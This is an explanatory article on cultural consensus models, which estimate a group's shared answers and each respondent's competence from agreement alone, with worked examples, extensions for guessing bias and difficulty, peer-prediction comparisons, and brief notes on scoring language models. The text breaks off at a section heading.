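# Cultural consensus models: estimating a group's shared answers, and scoring people and language models, without an answer key

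## The problem of scoring answers without an answer key

Cultural consensus models are statistical models that use many people's answers to the same questions to estimate which answers the group shares and how well each person knows them. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out the first such model for anthropologists doing fieldwork. Since 2024, researchers have also used consensus models to study language models.

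An ethnographer asks two dozen residents of a town which diseases are contagious, and the residents disagree about some of them. The ethnographer doesn't know the locally accepted answers or which residents are well informed. Either piece of information would help, because the ethnographer could score each resident against the accepted answers or get those answers from the well-informed residents.

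A developer who wants to know how well a language model's answers fit a community's norms has much the same problem. Suppose the questions are about manners, such as whether a guest should refuse the first offer of food. The developer doesn't belong to the community, and members who answer the questions sometimes disagree. Because the developer can't tell which members know the customs best, there is no answer key to check the model against.

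Both cases start from a table like this one, with invented answers to the question "Is this disease contagious?":

| | Measles | Arthritis | Polio | Flu | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resident A | yes | no | no | yes | ? |
| Resident B | yes | no | yes | yes | ? |
| Resident C | no | no | no | yes | ? |
| Language model | yes | no | yes | yes | ? |
| Answer key | ? | ? | ? | ? | |

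Each row of the table comes from a respondent, which can be a person or a language model (anthropologists usually say informant). The questions should form one domain, meaning a coherent set on one subject. The answer key is the list of answers the group shares, and a consensus model estimates it from the responses. In the 1986 model, competence is the probability that a respondent knows the group's answer to a question rather than guessing. The table has no gold labels, which are answers fixed as correct beforehand by an outside authority, such as a medical textbook.

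In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) distinguish the responses, the answer key, and the record of who got which question right. Any two of these determine the third. An examiner has the responses and the key, and so can mark the answers, but an ethnographer has only the responses. Batchelder and Romney point out that the same is true of a linguist studying the syntax of an unfamiliar language and of anyone pooling expert opinions. These researchers can all write sensible questions but don't know the right answers in advance.

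Anthropologists had particular reason to worry about this in the 1980s. Derek Freeman's 1983 book on Margaret Mead's work in Samoa had started a public argument about how ethnographers come to know what they report, and Romney and colleagues cite that argument as a motive for the model. Weller (2024), in *A. Kimball Romney*, a memoir of her former supervisor, traces the model's mathematics to a finding by H. Russell Bernard and coauthors that half of what informants recalled about their dealings with other people was wrong. Romney reanalysed those data and found that respondents' reliability predicted the accuracy of their reports. William Batchelder, a mathematical psychologist, heard the results and connected them to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury problem of 1785, which asks how the accuracy of a jury's verdict depends on the competence of its jurors. He then formalised the first consensus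 models.

### Why agreement can reveal knowledge

Romney and colleagues explain the basic idea by imagining a good set of questions about tennis, put to some players and some people who have never played. Players who know the game completely will all give the same answers, because each question has one correct answer. Non-players have to guess, so their answers vary. On a question with four options, two people who know the answer always match, while two people guessing blindly match about one time in four. An observer who had never heard of tennis could therefore identify the players by looking at who agrees with whom.

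Bernard explains in *Cultural Consensus Analysis* that, under specific conditions, a researcher who loses the answer key to a test can recover it from the answers of the most knowledgeable people. The conditions matter because the researcher is inferring knowledge from agreement, and that inference fails to the extent that something other than shared knowledge makes people agree.

The early field example is James Boster's study of how the Aguaruna of Peru name manioc, a root crop they grow in many named varieties. Boster led informants through gardens, stopped at each plant and asked what kind of manioc it was. He concluded that informants who agreed more with the others knew more about manioc. By this measure, women knew more than men. Women of the same kin and residential groups also agreed with each other more than unrelated women did.

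Boster's evidence that agreement reflected knowledge, and not just conformity, came partly from a retest. Informants who had agreed most with the group the first time also agreed most with their own earlier answers the second time. This is what we would expect if they remembered the names, since a person who guesses will often guess differently on another day. The retest can't rule out a mistake that many people share and remember well, but it is hard to say what such a mistake would be for a plant name, because a name that nearly every grower uses for a variety is its name.

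Better evidence would come from people whose expertise is known on other grounds. Romney and colleagues report that in Garro's 1983 work on beliefs about disease in Pichátaro, Mexico, older women and curers agreed with one another more than younger women and non-curers did. A curer's standing doesn't depend on how closely their answers match other people's, so this result is closer to an outside check than the retest is.

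Such uneven knowledge is normal, and the model relies on it. Romney and colleagues cite the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade's calculation that to learn ten million chunks of information by the age of twenty, a person would have to learn more than one a minute during every waking hour since birth. Nobody can learn a whole culture, so people specialise. The method works on one domain at a time because someone who knows a great deal about sailing may know little about tennis, and a single score across both would be hard to interpret.

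### What the 1986 model assumes

The model makes three assumptions. The first, which Romney and colleagues call "common truth", is that one fixed answer key applies to every respondent. "Truth" here means the group's answer, whatever it is. The assumption does not hold for a sample drawn from two communities with different answers, which requires later models that estimate several keys at once.

The next assumption, local independence, is that respondents' answers are independent of one another once the answer key and the competences are given. In practice, the researcher interviews people separately and doesn't let them confer. If the key were known, a researcher could check the assumption by marking the answers. Respondents' raw answers should correlate because everybody draws on the same key, but after marking, the correlation should drop to about zero. Knowing that one respondent got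 a question wrong should not help predict whether another did. Two students who copy from each other violate the assumption because they make the same mistakes.

Boster's manioc data probably strain it too. Zent and López-Zent, in *Ethnobotanical Convergence, Divergence, and Change among the Hotï of the Venezuelan Guayana*, summarise his findings as one shared Aguaruna model of manioc naming, with departures from it that follow sex, individual expertise, kinship, residence and exchange networks. Departures due to expertise aren't a problem, since the model measures differences in competence. But if sisters share a non-standard name for a variety, their agreement doesn't come from the common key, and a consensus model that ignores this will give them somewhat too much credit. Language models raise the same worry, since several may have learned from much the same text.

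The last assumption is that all the questions are equally difficult, so that each respondent has a single competence across the whole list. Romney and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption and that real questionnaires probably violate it often. They suggest a weaker version that captures what matters, which is that people who do better on some of the questions should also do better on others. In their simulations, the method still worked with fairly large differences in difficulty. They nevertheless advise against relying heavily on the estimated answer to any single question, because a researcher can't prove that the question belongs in the domain or is about as hard as the rest.

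When data violate these assumptions, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't apply. The questions may not form a real domain, or the respondents may not share knowledge of it. A researcher can often detect the problem from the pattern of agreement among respondents before relying on an estimated answer key.

### Facts, norms and preferences

So far, an answer key could be a list of several kinds of things. It could be a list of facts. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a true-false test of general knowledge, with items such as the capital of Hungary, which can be checked in an almanac. It could also be a list of beliefs or norms that a group shares, such as which diseases are contagious or when it is appropriate to punish a child. Or somebody might run the procedure on private preferences, such as favourite foods, and get a list of the most popular choices.

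Romney and colleagues claim the first two uses and reject the last. They require questions that belong to a shared belief system, and say that preference data need another kind of model. This is because a person who gives the wrong capital of Hungary lacks knowledge that others have, while having an unusual favourite food doesn't show a lack of knowledge. The calculation might still produce a number for a person's preferences, but it would be a mistake to call that number competence.

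Whether a question measures a norm or a preference can depend on its wording. Bernard lists "good things to do on a weekend" among the domains that suit the method, along with medicinal plants and names for ethnic groups. Asking people what they enjoy doing at the weekend would collect their preferences, while asking what is locally considered a good way to spend it would collect answers about a norm, which some people know better than others.

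Facts and shared beliefs are also easy to confuse, because the estimate looks the same for both. The disease question from the opening comes from fieldwork in a Guatemalan town, where Weller asked 24 people to sort 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. Romney and colleagues reanalysed the answers. All 24 people called measles contagious and arthritis non-contagious, but 17 called polio non-contagious, although it is contagious. An ethnographer recording what people in the town believe should almost certainly still enter "not contagious" for polio in the key, and a resident who knew the medical facts would then get a slightly lower competence score. That key would describe local belief correctly, but it would be dangerous to use as medical advice.

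The same thing can happen when the researcher wants facts. On the general-knowledge test, the consensus key had one wrong answer out of 40. Most of the students believed that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, so that became the answer in the key. Romney and colleagues say that one can never completely guard against such errors. A consensus model finds the group's answer, and whether that answer is true depends on how the group arrived at it.

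Weller describes the model as a way to measure shared knowledge, values and norms, but a respondent can know a norm and reject it. Asked whether spanking is appropriate, such a person may give a personal view and score low, or report the local view and score high. The 1986 model has only one competence score for each respondent, which doesn't separate ignorance from dissent. The researcher therefore has to word the question to ask either what the respondent thinks or what people in the community think. This choice is just as important with a language model, because the two wordings may produce different answers.

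### Competence and fixed labels

Competence in this model applies to one domain and one group. A value of 0.7 means that the respondent knows the group's answer to about seven questions in ten and guesses at the rest. In work on language models, "cultural competence" often has the much broader meaning of skill in dealing with people from a culture, including noticing when a custom matters, choosing a suitable tone and giving advice that fits someone's circumstances. A language model could match a community's answers to forty yes-or-no questions about etiquette and still be rude in conversation. From here on, "competence" always has the narrower meaning.

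Consensus models also differ from the usual way of testing language models, which is to use a benchmark. A benchmark is a set of questions with gold labels, the answers its makers fixed as correct before any language model was tested. A language model's score is the share of its answers that match those labels. For a question like the capital of Hungary, a benchmark is the better method because it is simple and can show that a whole group of respondents is wrong, which a consensus model can't do.

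For a community's norms, it is less clear where the gold labels should come from. Benchmark makers who take the majority answer of a few annotators are already estimating an answer key, but they count every annotator equally and often don't record how close the vote was. A consensus model makes this estimation explicit. It gives more weight to respondents who appear to know the domain and attaches a probability to each answer in the key. To use one, the researcher has to collect several people's answers to a set of related questions and defend the three assumptions for that group.

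## Estimating competence and the answer key from agreement

The 1986 model estimates competence first and the answer key afterwards. A researcher counts how often each pair of respondents gives the same answers, uses those counts to estimate how much each respondent knows, and gives better-informed respondents more weight when estimating the answer to each question. Romney and colleagues show the whole calculation for four of the 41 students who took their general-knowledge test. They chose two students who did well and two who did badly.

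### From competence to matches

Suppose a question has L possible answers. A respondent with competence D knows the right answer with probability D, where "right" means the answer in the group's key. Otherwise the respondent guesses, and a blind guess is right one time in L. The probability of a right answer is therefore

D + (1 − D)/L.

On a test with five options per question, someone with a competence of .7 gets 70% of the questions right by knowing the answers and another 6% by guessing, for a total of 76%. An examiner who has the key can calculate competence from the score. If T is the share of right answers and L is the number of options per question, then competence is D = (LT − 1)/(L − 1), which is the usual correction for guessing.

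An ethnographer doesn't have T, but can count how often two respondents give the same answer. Call their competences D₁ and D₂. They match if both know the answer, which has probability D₁D₂. They also match if one knows the answer and the other guesses it, which has probability D₁(1 − D₂)/L + D₂(1 − D₁)/L. Finally, both may guess and happen to pick the same option, right or wrong, with probability (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L. Multiplying the probabilities like this is legitimate only under local independence. When we add everything up, most of the terms cancel, and the probability of a match is

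M₁₂ = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

This is the formula for a single respondent again, with the product D₁D₂ in place of D. The same correction for guessing therefore works, and the corrected match

C₁₂ = (LM₁₂ − 1)/(L − 1)

is an estimate of D₁D₂. For true-false questions it is just twice the share of matches, minus one. Two people who agree on half the questions have a corrected match of zero, because coin tosses would agree that often.

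Students 5 and 9 in the example gave the same answer to 34 of the 40 questions. That is a match rate of .85 and a corrected match of .70. The corrected matches for all six pairs are:

| | Student 5 | Student 9 | Student 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student 2 | .35 | .25 | .10 |
| Student 5 | | .70 | .05 |
| Student 9 | | | .15 |

Students 5 and 9 agree with each other far more than any other pair does, and student 29 agrees with each of the others barely more than expected by chance. From this alone, a reader could guess that students 5 and 9 are the two good students.

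### Why three respondents are enough

A single corrected match doesn't separate the two competences. A value of .70 could come from two people with competences of about .84, or from one person who knows everything and another who knows 70%. Adding a third respondent solves this, because there are now three pairs and three unknowns:

C₁₂ = D₁D₂, C₁₃ = D₁D₃, C₂₃ = D₂D₃.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves D₁² on its own, so

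D₁ = √(C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃).

For students 2, 5 and 9, this gives student 2 a competence of √(.35 × .25 / .70), or .35, student 5 a competence of .99, and student 9 a competence of .71. Romney and colleagues had the real answers to this test, and the students' actual scores, corrected for guessing, were .35, .80 and .80. Agreement among three students was therefore enough, without an answer key, to estimate student 2's competence almost exactly and to place the other two well above student 2.

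The model takes the positive square root, which assumes that respondents do at least as well as guessing. Making all three competences negative would leave the product of each pair unchanged. On a true-false test, a negative competence means being right less than half the time, so the matches can't distinguish a group that mostly knows the answers from one that reliably gives the opposite ones.

Solutions from three respondents can also be very unstable. If we use students 5, 9 and 29 instead, student 9's competence comes out as √(.70 × .15 / .05) = 1.45, an impossible value. The result is so high because the denominator is only .05. Students 5 and 29 matched on 21 of 40 questions, and one more match would have raised the denominator to .10 and lowered student 9's competence to 1.02. When one of the three respondents knows very little, small chance differences in guessing have large effects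 on the result.

### Fitting all the pairs at once

The remedy is to use every pair. Four respondents make six pairs, and 41 make 820, so there are soon many more equations than unknowns. No set of competences will satisfy all the equations exactly, because the match rates contain some luck. The researcher instead uses a least-squares fit, which finds the competences that minimize the sum of the squared differences between each pair's corrected match and the product of their two competences.

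Romney and colleagues estimated competence with an ordinary statistics program for factor analysis, a technique that explains a table of correlations by a small number of underlying quantities called factors. They entered the table of corrected matches and asked for one factor. Each respondent's loading, which measures how strongly the respondent is tied to that factor, is the estimate of their competence. The researchers used a version of factor analysis that ignores the table's diagonal, where each respondent is compared with themselves, because that agreement is always perfect and doesn't show what the respondent knows. If the model's assumptions hold, one factor should explain nearly everything in the table apart from sampling noise. The eigenvalue test for a single culture relies on this expectation.

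The results for the four students are:

| | Estimated from these four | Estimated from all 41 | Scored with the real answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student 2 | .36 | .33 | .35 |
| Student 5 | .90 | .78 | .80 |
| Student 9 | .76 | .74 | .80 |
| Student 29 | .12 | .18 | .25 |

The fit no longer produces the impossible value of 1.45, but it is a compromise. It predicts a corrected match of about .11 between students 5 and 29, where the observed value was .05. The estimate of student 5's competence from four students is still too high, which affects the answer key.

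### Weighing the votes

Once the competences have been estimated, the researcher can estimate the answer key with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Before seeing the responses, the researcher treats "true" and "false" as equally likely, and then calculates how probable the observed responses would be if the right answer were "true" and if it were "false".

Two respondents with competences of .8 and .2 answer a true-false question correctly with probabilities .9 and .6. If "true" is right, the chance that both answer "true" is .9 × .6 = .54. If "false" is right, both must be wrong to answer "true", which has a chance of .1 × .4 = .04. When both answer "true", the probability that "true" is right is therefore .54/(.54 + .04), or about .93. If the weaker respondent answers "false" instead, the same calculation gives about .86, so the weaker respondent's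 dissent makes a small difference.

With more respondents it is easier to add than to multiply. A respondent is right with probability (1 + D)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − D)/2, so each vote multiplies the odds by (1 + D)/(1 − D). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)).

The researcher adds up the weights of the respondents who gave each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. A respondent who knows nothing has a weight of zero. The weight is 1.10 at a competence of .5, 1.73 at .7 and 2.94 at .9. One respondent at .9 therefore outvotes two at .5, but not three. For questions with more than two options, the researcher likewise compares how probable the responses would be if each option were the correct answer.

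The four students' weights are .77 for student 2, 3.04 for student 5, 2.02 for student 9 and .26 for student 29. (The two-digit competences in the table give slightly lower weights, because Romney and colleagues calculated with more decimals than they printed.) On three of the 40 questions, students 2 and 5 answered "true" while students 9 and 29 answered "false", so a majority vote would be tied. The weights for "true" add up to 3.81 and those for "false" to 2.28, a difference of 1.53. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 4.6 to 1, or a probability of .82, that the answer is "true".

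The model got two of those three questions wrong, partly because it treats estimated competences as if they were known. If we use the students' real scores instead, the answers of students 5 and 9 cancel out, because both scored .80. Only the two weak students' answers then affect the result, and the probability of "true" drops to about .55. The original probability was much too high because four students were too few to measure student 5's competence well.

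The model recovered 37 of the test's 40 correct answers from the four students' responses. It gave 28 of its 40 answers a probability of at least .99, and all 28 were right. Romney and colleagues call it remarkable that four informants, two of them rather bad, could do so well.

The weighting added roughly two correct answers to what a majority vote would have achieved with coin tosses to break ties. On the 30 questions where the students didn't split evenly, a simple majority vote would have given the same answers as the model, all of them right. The other ten questions were two-against-two splits, and the model got seven of them right, where coin tosses would get about five. On one question, three students gave the right answer but barely outweighed student 5, whose answer the model gave a probability of .4999.

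### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test a consensus model on questions that already have an answer key, even though the model isn't needed there. They run the model on the responses without the key, then compare its results with the key.

For all 41 students, the competences estimated from matches correlated at .93 with the students' real scores. The estimates averaged .54, slightly above the real average of .49. Romney and colleagues attribute this partly to the Spartacus error in the estimated key, which gave credit to everyone who shared the mistake. This error can't explain the whole difference, because rescoring one question would move the average by .05 only if every student had missed it. They also tried the method on two class examinations. The correlation with real scores was .978 for a psychology final with 60 students and five options per question, and .89 for a midterm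 with 35 students and four options.

These high correlations show that a researcher can recover a test score without the key, but they don't show how well that score reflects what the student knows. The model's estimate and the real score both come from the same set of answers. A student who makes several lucky guesses gets a higher score and also agrees more often with the well-informed students, which raises the model's estimate too.

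*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* points out that many uses of competence estimates assume that the estimates reflect real variation in knowledge, and it discusses Weller's work on groups in which nobody knows more than anybody else. By a rough calculation, if all 41 students had a competence of .49 and all the questions were equally hard, guessing alone would give their competence scores on 40 true-false questions a standard deviation of about .14. The observed standard deviation was .19. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so luck could account for about half of the variance in the scores. Student 5 almost certainly knows more than student 29, but it would take a much longer list of questions to show that a respondent at .55 knows more than one at .45.

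A better test would change what people know and see whether the estimates follow. Aßfalg and Erdfelder (2011) did this in *CAML* with a memory experiment. Thirty-two students at the University of Mannheim studied a list of 70 words and then judged whether each of 100 words was old or new. Half the students saw each word for four seconds and the rest for half a second. The experimenters also set the share of old words in the test to either 30% or 70%, to change how readily people answered "old" when they were unsure. They then ran a consensus model on four groups of eight students without using the real answers. Unlike the 1986 version, their model estimates each person's response bias, here the tendency to guess "old", as well as their competence.

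Students who had studied the words for longer had higher estimated competences, but their estimated tendency to guess "old" didn't change significantly. A higher share of old words changed the guessing tendency but didn't significantly change competence. The estimated competences of individuals correlated at .96 with those calculated from the real answers. The model recovered 96.25% of the key, compared with 92.25% for a majority vote. With 400 test words, the weighting cut the errors by about half, from 31 to 15. The model fitted three of the four groups well, and fitted the fourth once Aßfalg and Erdfelder left out a participant with a perfect memory.

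The design favoured the model in one respect, because each group mixed four students who had studied the words properly with four who had barely seen them, and weighting helps most when competence is very unequal. If everyone had known about the same amount, the weights would have been nearly equal and the model would have amounted to a majority vote. Still, field researchers often face a mixture of experts and novices, and the experiment is good evidence that the model can be used to tell them apart.

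Eyewitnesses are a more natural case, since they see different amounts of the same event. In *Extracting the Truth From Conflicting Eyewitness Reports*, Waubert de Puiseau, Aßfalg and colleagues (2012) had people watch a video and answer questions about it. Estimated competence was higher for witnesses who had more information available to them. For groups of 4 to 15 witnesses, the consensus model also gave a more accurate reconstruction of the event than a majority vote did, and its advantage was greater in the larger groups. We'd expect this if small groups provide too few pairs to estimate the weights properly, as happened with the four students.

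All of these tests use facts, because the researcher needs known answers to check against. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests don't establish how well the method works outside the classroom. The case for using the model on norms depends partly on these results holding there too.

### How many respondents a study needs

Romney and colleagues also used the model to calculate how many respondents a researcher needs. In their best-known result, nine people with a mean competence of .7 are enough to determine the answers to at least 95% of true-false questions at a confidence level of .99. Readers can check this by hand.

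Each of the nine is right with probability .85, so each vote has a weight of 1.73. A confidence of .99 means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. A lead of two votes gives only 3.5 and a lead of three gives 5.2, so the nine must split at least six to three. They will do so in favour of the right answer about 97% of the time. Most of the remaining questions stay undecided, and the chance of a split of at least six to three for the wrong answer is below one in a thousand.

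For the same two targets, the required number of people rises quickly as mean competence falls, from 14 at .6 to 23 at .5. Romney and colleagues give no figures below .5 because they think data with lower competence probably don't fit the model. They also advise against reading the numbers too literally, since more respondents can occasionally do worse. Seven people at .7 reach the required lead about 93% of the time, but eight do so only about 89% of the time, because an even-sized group can't have a lead of three and must get to four.

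These samples are tiny by the standards of test construction, for which one textbook recommends 300 to 1,000 people. Test construction needs larger samples partly because a psychologist wants to measure each question's properties on a continuous scale, while an ethnographer only wants to choose between two answers, and the people in the sample usually know the correct one.

The table shows a best case, because the calculation assumes that all respondents have the same competence and that the researcher knows what it is. According to Romney and colleagues, a group with unequal competence never needs more people than a uniform group with the same mean. Not knowing the competences is a bigger problem, because they have to be estimated from how often pairs of respondents match. Nine respondents make only 36 pairs, and with a short list of questions their match rates will be noisy, but the table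 doesn't include the number of questions needed. The most important assumption is that the nine answer independently. If they had all learned their answers from the same neighbour, they would provide little more information than one respondent, but the calculated confidence would still be close to 1.

### When most people are wrong

The sample-size calculation also assumes that each respondent is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. In the model, people either know the answer or guess, and a guess on a true-false question is right half the time. The model does not account for people who confidently believe something false.

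The Spartacus question shows what happens when such people exist. With an average competence of about .5, roughly three quarters of the 41 students should have been right on any given question. The chance that a majority would be wrong through unlucky guessing is about three in ten thousand, so a false belief shared by many students is a far more likely explanation. The model can't represent shared false beliefs, so it counts the students' agreement as knowledge. Romney and colleagues report that the probabilities in the 41-student key were so close to 0 and 1 that they were uninteresting, so nothing in the output marked this answer as doubtful. Asking more students would only have moved the estimated probability of the wrong answer closer to 1.

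Weighting can sometimes let a minority's answer win. If the few who disagree have done well on the other questions, their votes count for more, and student 5 came very close to outvoting three people. But this works only when the people who are right about the difficult question also did better than the others on the rest of the list.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person to answer a question and then predict how other people will answer it. The researcher then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

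The main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this tend to know that most people will get it wrong. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, so almost everybody on both sides predicts a large share of yes votes. The real share is lower than the average prediction, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

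Asking people how confident they are wouldn't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two invented questions. On both, two thirds of people answer yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the others answer no with a confidence of 5/6, yet the right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The questions differ in how many people would have said yes if the facts had been otherwise. On the first, which is like the Philadelphia question, about 95% would have said yes if the right answer had been "yes". On the second, only a sixth would have said yes if the right answer had been "no". Respondents who understood this would predict on average about 81% yes votes on the first question and 42% on the second. The actual two thirds is lower than predicted on the first and higher than predicted on the second, so comparing the votes with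 the predictions identifies the right answer to each.

That proof covers a single question. A consensus model uses answers to many questions, which can be used to estimate whose votes to trust. But if the dissenters' other answers don't distinguish them from the majority, the model has the same limitation as a simple vote count on the Philadelphia question.

Conversely, peer prediction can mislead a researcher who is studying beliefs. Suppose that in the Guatemalan town where most people called polio non-contagious, the minority had known the medical facts and expected their neighbours to disagree, and that everyone had therefore predicted a larger majority for "non-contagious" than there actually was. The surprisingly popular answer would have been "contagious", which is medically correct but misdescribes local belief. Peer prediction helps get closer to the truth when a crowd is mistaken,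 so it suits questions about capitals much better than questions about what a community thinks.

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items in which people judged state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions show how a majority can be worse than its members. Shown a work priced at $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption many times. Errors fell most for the state capitals, by 48%, and by only 14% for the trivia. On most of the trivia questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information.

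McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, used the same data to compare their model of votes and peer predictions with a more recent version of the consensus model that allows for response bias and differences in question difficulty. For 220 respondents, the correlation between estimated expertise and actual accuracy was .79 with the peer prediction model and .74 with the consensus model. The two models were about equally good at finding the right answers in most of the studies, although the peer prediction model did better on state capitals in one of the student groups.

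This is a surprisingly good result for a model that assumes the consensus is right, but it depended on how the researchers had coded the answers. When McCoy and Prelec swapped "true" and "false" for half of the questions in each study, the consensus model's accuracy fell to about chance in four of the seven studies, while their own model was hardly affected. They explain that the consensus model had relied partly on its estimate of each person's tendency to answer "true". Every statement about capitals had named the state's largest city, so people who didn't know the capital presumably leaned towards "true", and the model could correct for that as long as the lean was always in the same direction. This correction relied on a regularity in the wording of the questions rather than on any ability to detect when a majority is wrong.

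Peer prediction is less impressive when nobody can know the answer yet. In three studies with plans registered in advance, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to forecast sports results and the 2018 US elections. The share of correct forecasts was:

| Forecasts and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
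| --- | --- | --- |
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, students with high scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 election races, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, respondents with high scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Among the more knowledgeable forecasters, the surprisingly popular rule came out slightly ahead each time. For the football games, its lead was two and a half games out of 216. The result also depended on how Rutchick and colleagues identified the knowledgeable people. Among those who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of the races right and a majority vote got 77.3%. The rule needs a minority who know something that others don't and who realise that they are in the minority, and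 there may not be many such people when the question is who will win a football game next Sunday.

The advantage also doesn't automatically extend to language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which combines the answers of several models, describes the plain surprisingly popular rule as weaker in theory than a majority vote in that setting. The best results in the paper mostly came from other rules that use information beyond the votes. These rules also did better than a method published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, which resembles a consensus model in that it estimates each respondent's pattern of errors without an answer key.

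## Choosing a model for bias, difficulty and rating scales

The 1986 model assumes that people who don't know an answer are as likely to guess "true" as "false", but many people lean one way. Suppose two respondents know nothing about a subject and each says "true" to 80% of the questions, whatever they are about. Both say "true" on 64% of the questions and "false" on 4%, so they match on 68%, which gives a corrected match of .36. If the two are equally competent, each appears to have a competence of √.36, or .6, when the real value is zero.

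Adding more respondents of this kind doesn't expose the error. Every pair has an expected corrected match of .36, so a single factor fits the whole table, and the estimated answer key is almost entirely "true".

The harm done by this kind of response bias depends on how much people know. Take two respondents with the same competence D who say "true" on a share g of their guesses, and suppose that half the answers in the key are "true". Their expected corrected match is

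D² + (1 − D)²(2g − 1)².

Only D², the square of competence, reflects knowledge. The rest of the agreement between two respondents comes from their guessing habits. If both answer "true" on 80% of their guesses, a real competence of .3 is estimated as .52, but .74 is estimated as .76. Well-informed people rarely guess, so their guessing habits hardly matter. The bias is most misleading in groups that know little, where a researcher most needs low estimates as a warning.

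### Covariances instead of matches

Batchelder and Romney's 1988 remedy is to code "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, and calculate the covariance of two respondents' answers across the questions. This is the average product of their answers minus the product of their average answers. For the two ignorant respondents it is .64 − .8 × .8, which is zero, as it should be. The covariance is positive when two people say "true" to the same questions more often than we'd expect from how often each says "true" overall.

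For respondents who know something, the model implies that

covariance = D₁D₂ × π(1 − π),

where π is the share of questions to which the group's answer is "true". The guessing habits have dropped out, so the researcher can rescale the covariances and factor-analyse them just like corrected matches.

The covariance method assumes that π, the share of "true" answers in the key, is one half, but the key is unknown. If π is actually 70%, the method estimates a competence of .7 as .64, which few researchers would worry about. If π is 90%, the estimate falls to .42. Researchers can guard against this by reversing the wording of a random half of the statements, which brings the key close to an even split. Reversing statements doesn't help the matching method, because two people who say "true" by habit also agree on the reversed statements.

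*Bayesian Cultural Consensus Theory*, by Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder, describes the programs ANTHROPAC and UCINET. ANTHROPAC is a free DOS program that uses matches, and UCINET is a commercial Windows program that uses covariances. Neither estimates how each respondent guesses or allows some questions to be harder than others.

### The Bayesian true/false model

A fuller model gives each respondent a guessing bias g, the probability of guessing "true" when they don't know. If Z is 1 when the group's answer is "true" and 0 when it is "false", the probability that the respondent says "true" is

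ZD + (1 − D)g.

The bias also changes how much an answer should count. The answer a person favours when guessing is weaker evidence, and the other answer is stronger evidence. If someone has a competence of .5 and guesses neutrally, either answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 3. If that person instead says "true" on 80% of guesses, they answer "true" to 90% of the questions where the group's answer is "true" and 40% of those where it is "false". Their "true" then multiplies the odds in its favour by only 2.25, while their "false" multiplies the odds in its favour by 6.

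To let questions differ in difficulty, the model replaces the single competence D with a value for each pair of respondent and question. It combines the respondent's ability θ and the question's difficulty δ, both between 0 and 1, by a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

D = θ(1 − δ) / [θ(1 − δ) + δ(1 − θ)].

At a difficulty of .5, competence equals ability. A respondent with an ability of .7 knows the answer to a question of difficulty .2 with probability .90, and to one of difficulty .8 with probability .37. The formula allows difficulty to vary between questions, but a question that is hard for one respondent still has to be hard for everybody. It doesn't cover a question about fishing that is easy for fishermen and hard for farmers who are otherwise better informed.

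Bayesian estimation finds the abilities, biases, difficulties and answers together. The researcher begins with a prior distribution for each one, usually treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A computer then draws thousands of complete sets of these values, with more probable sets appearing more often. If "true" is the answer to a question in 82% of the draws, its probability is .82. Since competences vary from draw to draw, uncertainty about them carries over to the answer key. The 1986 procedure doesn't carry this uncertainty over, which is partly why it was overconfident about the four students' answers.

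Oravecz and colleagues applied a version of the model with guessing bias to the Guatemalan answers about contagious diseases. Mean competence was .74. The average guessing bias was .55, which is close to neutral, but its standard deviation across the 24 people was .20, so some leaned quite strongly towards "contagious" or "not contagious" when guessing. At that level of competence, ignoring the bias would probably have changed the average estimate little.

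They also tested whether the full model could recover known values from artificial data with 25 respondents and 50 questions. On average, the estimates of ability and guessing bias were each off by about .09, and those of difficulty by .12. The model got about two of the 50 answers wrong, nearly always on very hard questions. In a comparison with UCINET on data of the same size, the Bayesian estimates of competence were off by .086 on average and UCINET's by .098, and both programs recovered every answer. The gain was small, but all the artificial respondents guessed neutrally and all the questions were equally hard, so the comparison left out the problems that the extra parameters address.

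A researcher can either vary or hold constant each of competence, guessing bias and difficulty, which gives eight versions of the model. Oravecz and colleagues compare versions using the Deviance Information Criterion, a score that combines how badly a version fits the data with a penalty for its complexity. Lower scores are better.

Some respondents say "don't know" instead of guessing. Researchers have often replaced these answers with coin tosses, which is tolerable when there are few of them but not when there are many. Scoring them as wrong makes cautious people appear to know less than equally ignorant people who guess. *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) adds a willingness to guess, which is the probability that a respondent who doesn't know the answer will guess rather than say "don't know". This lets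 the model distinguish between being uninformed, being misinformed and being cautious.

### The informal method for ratings

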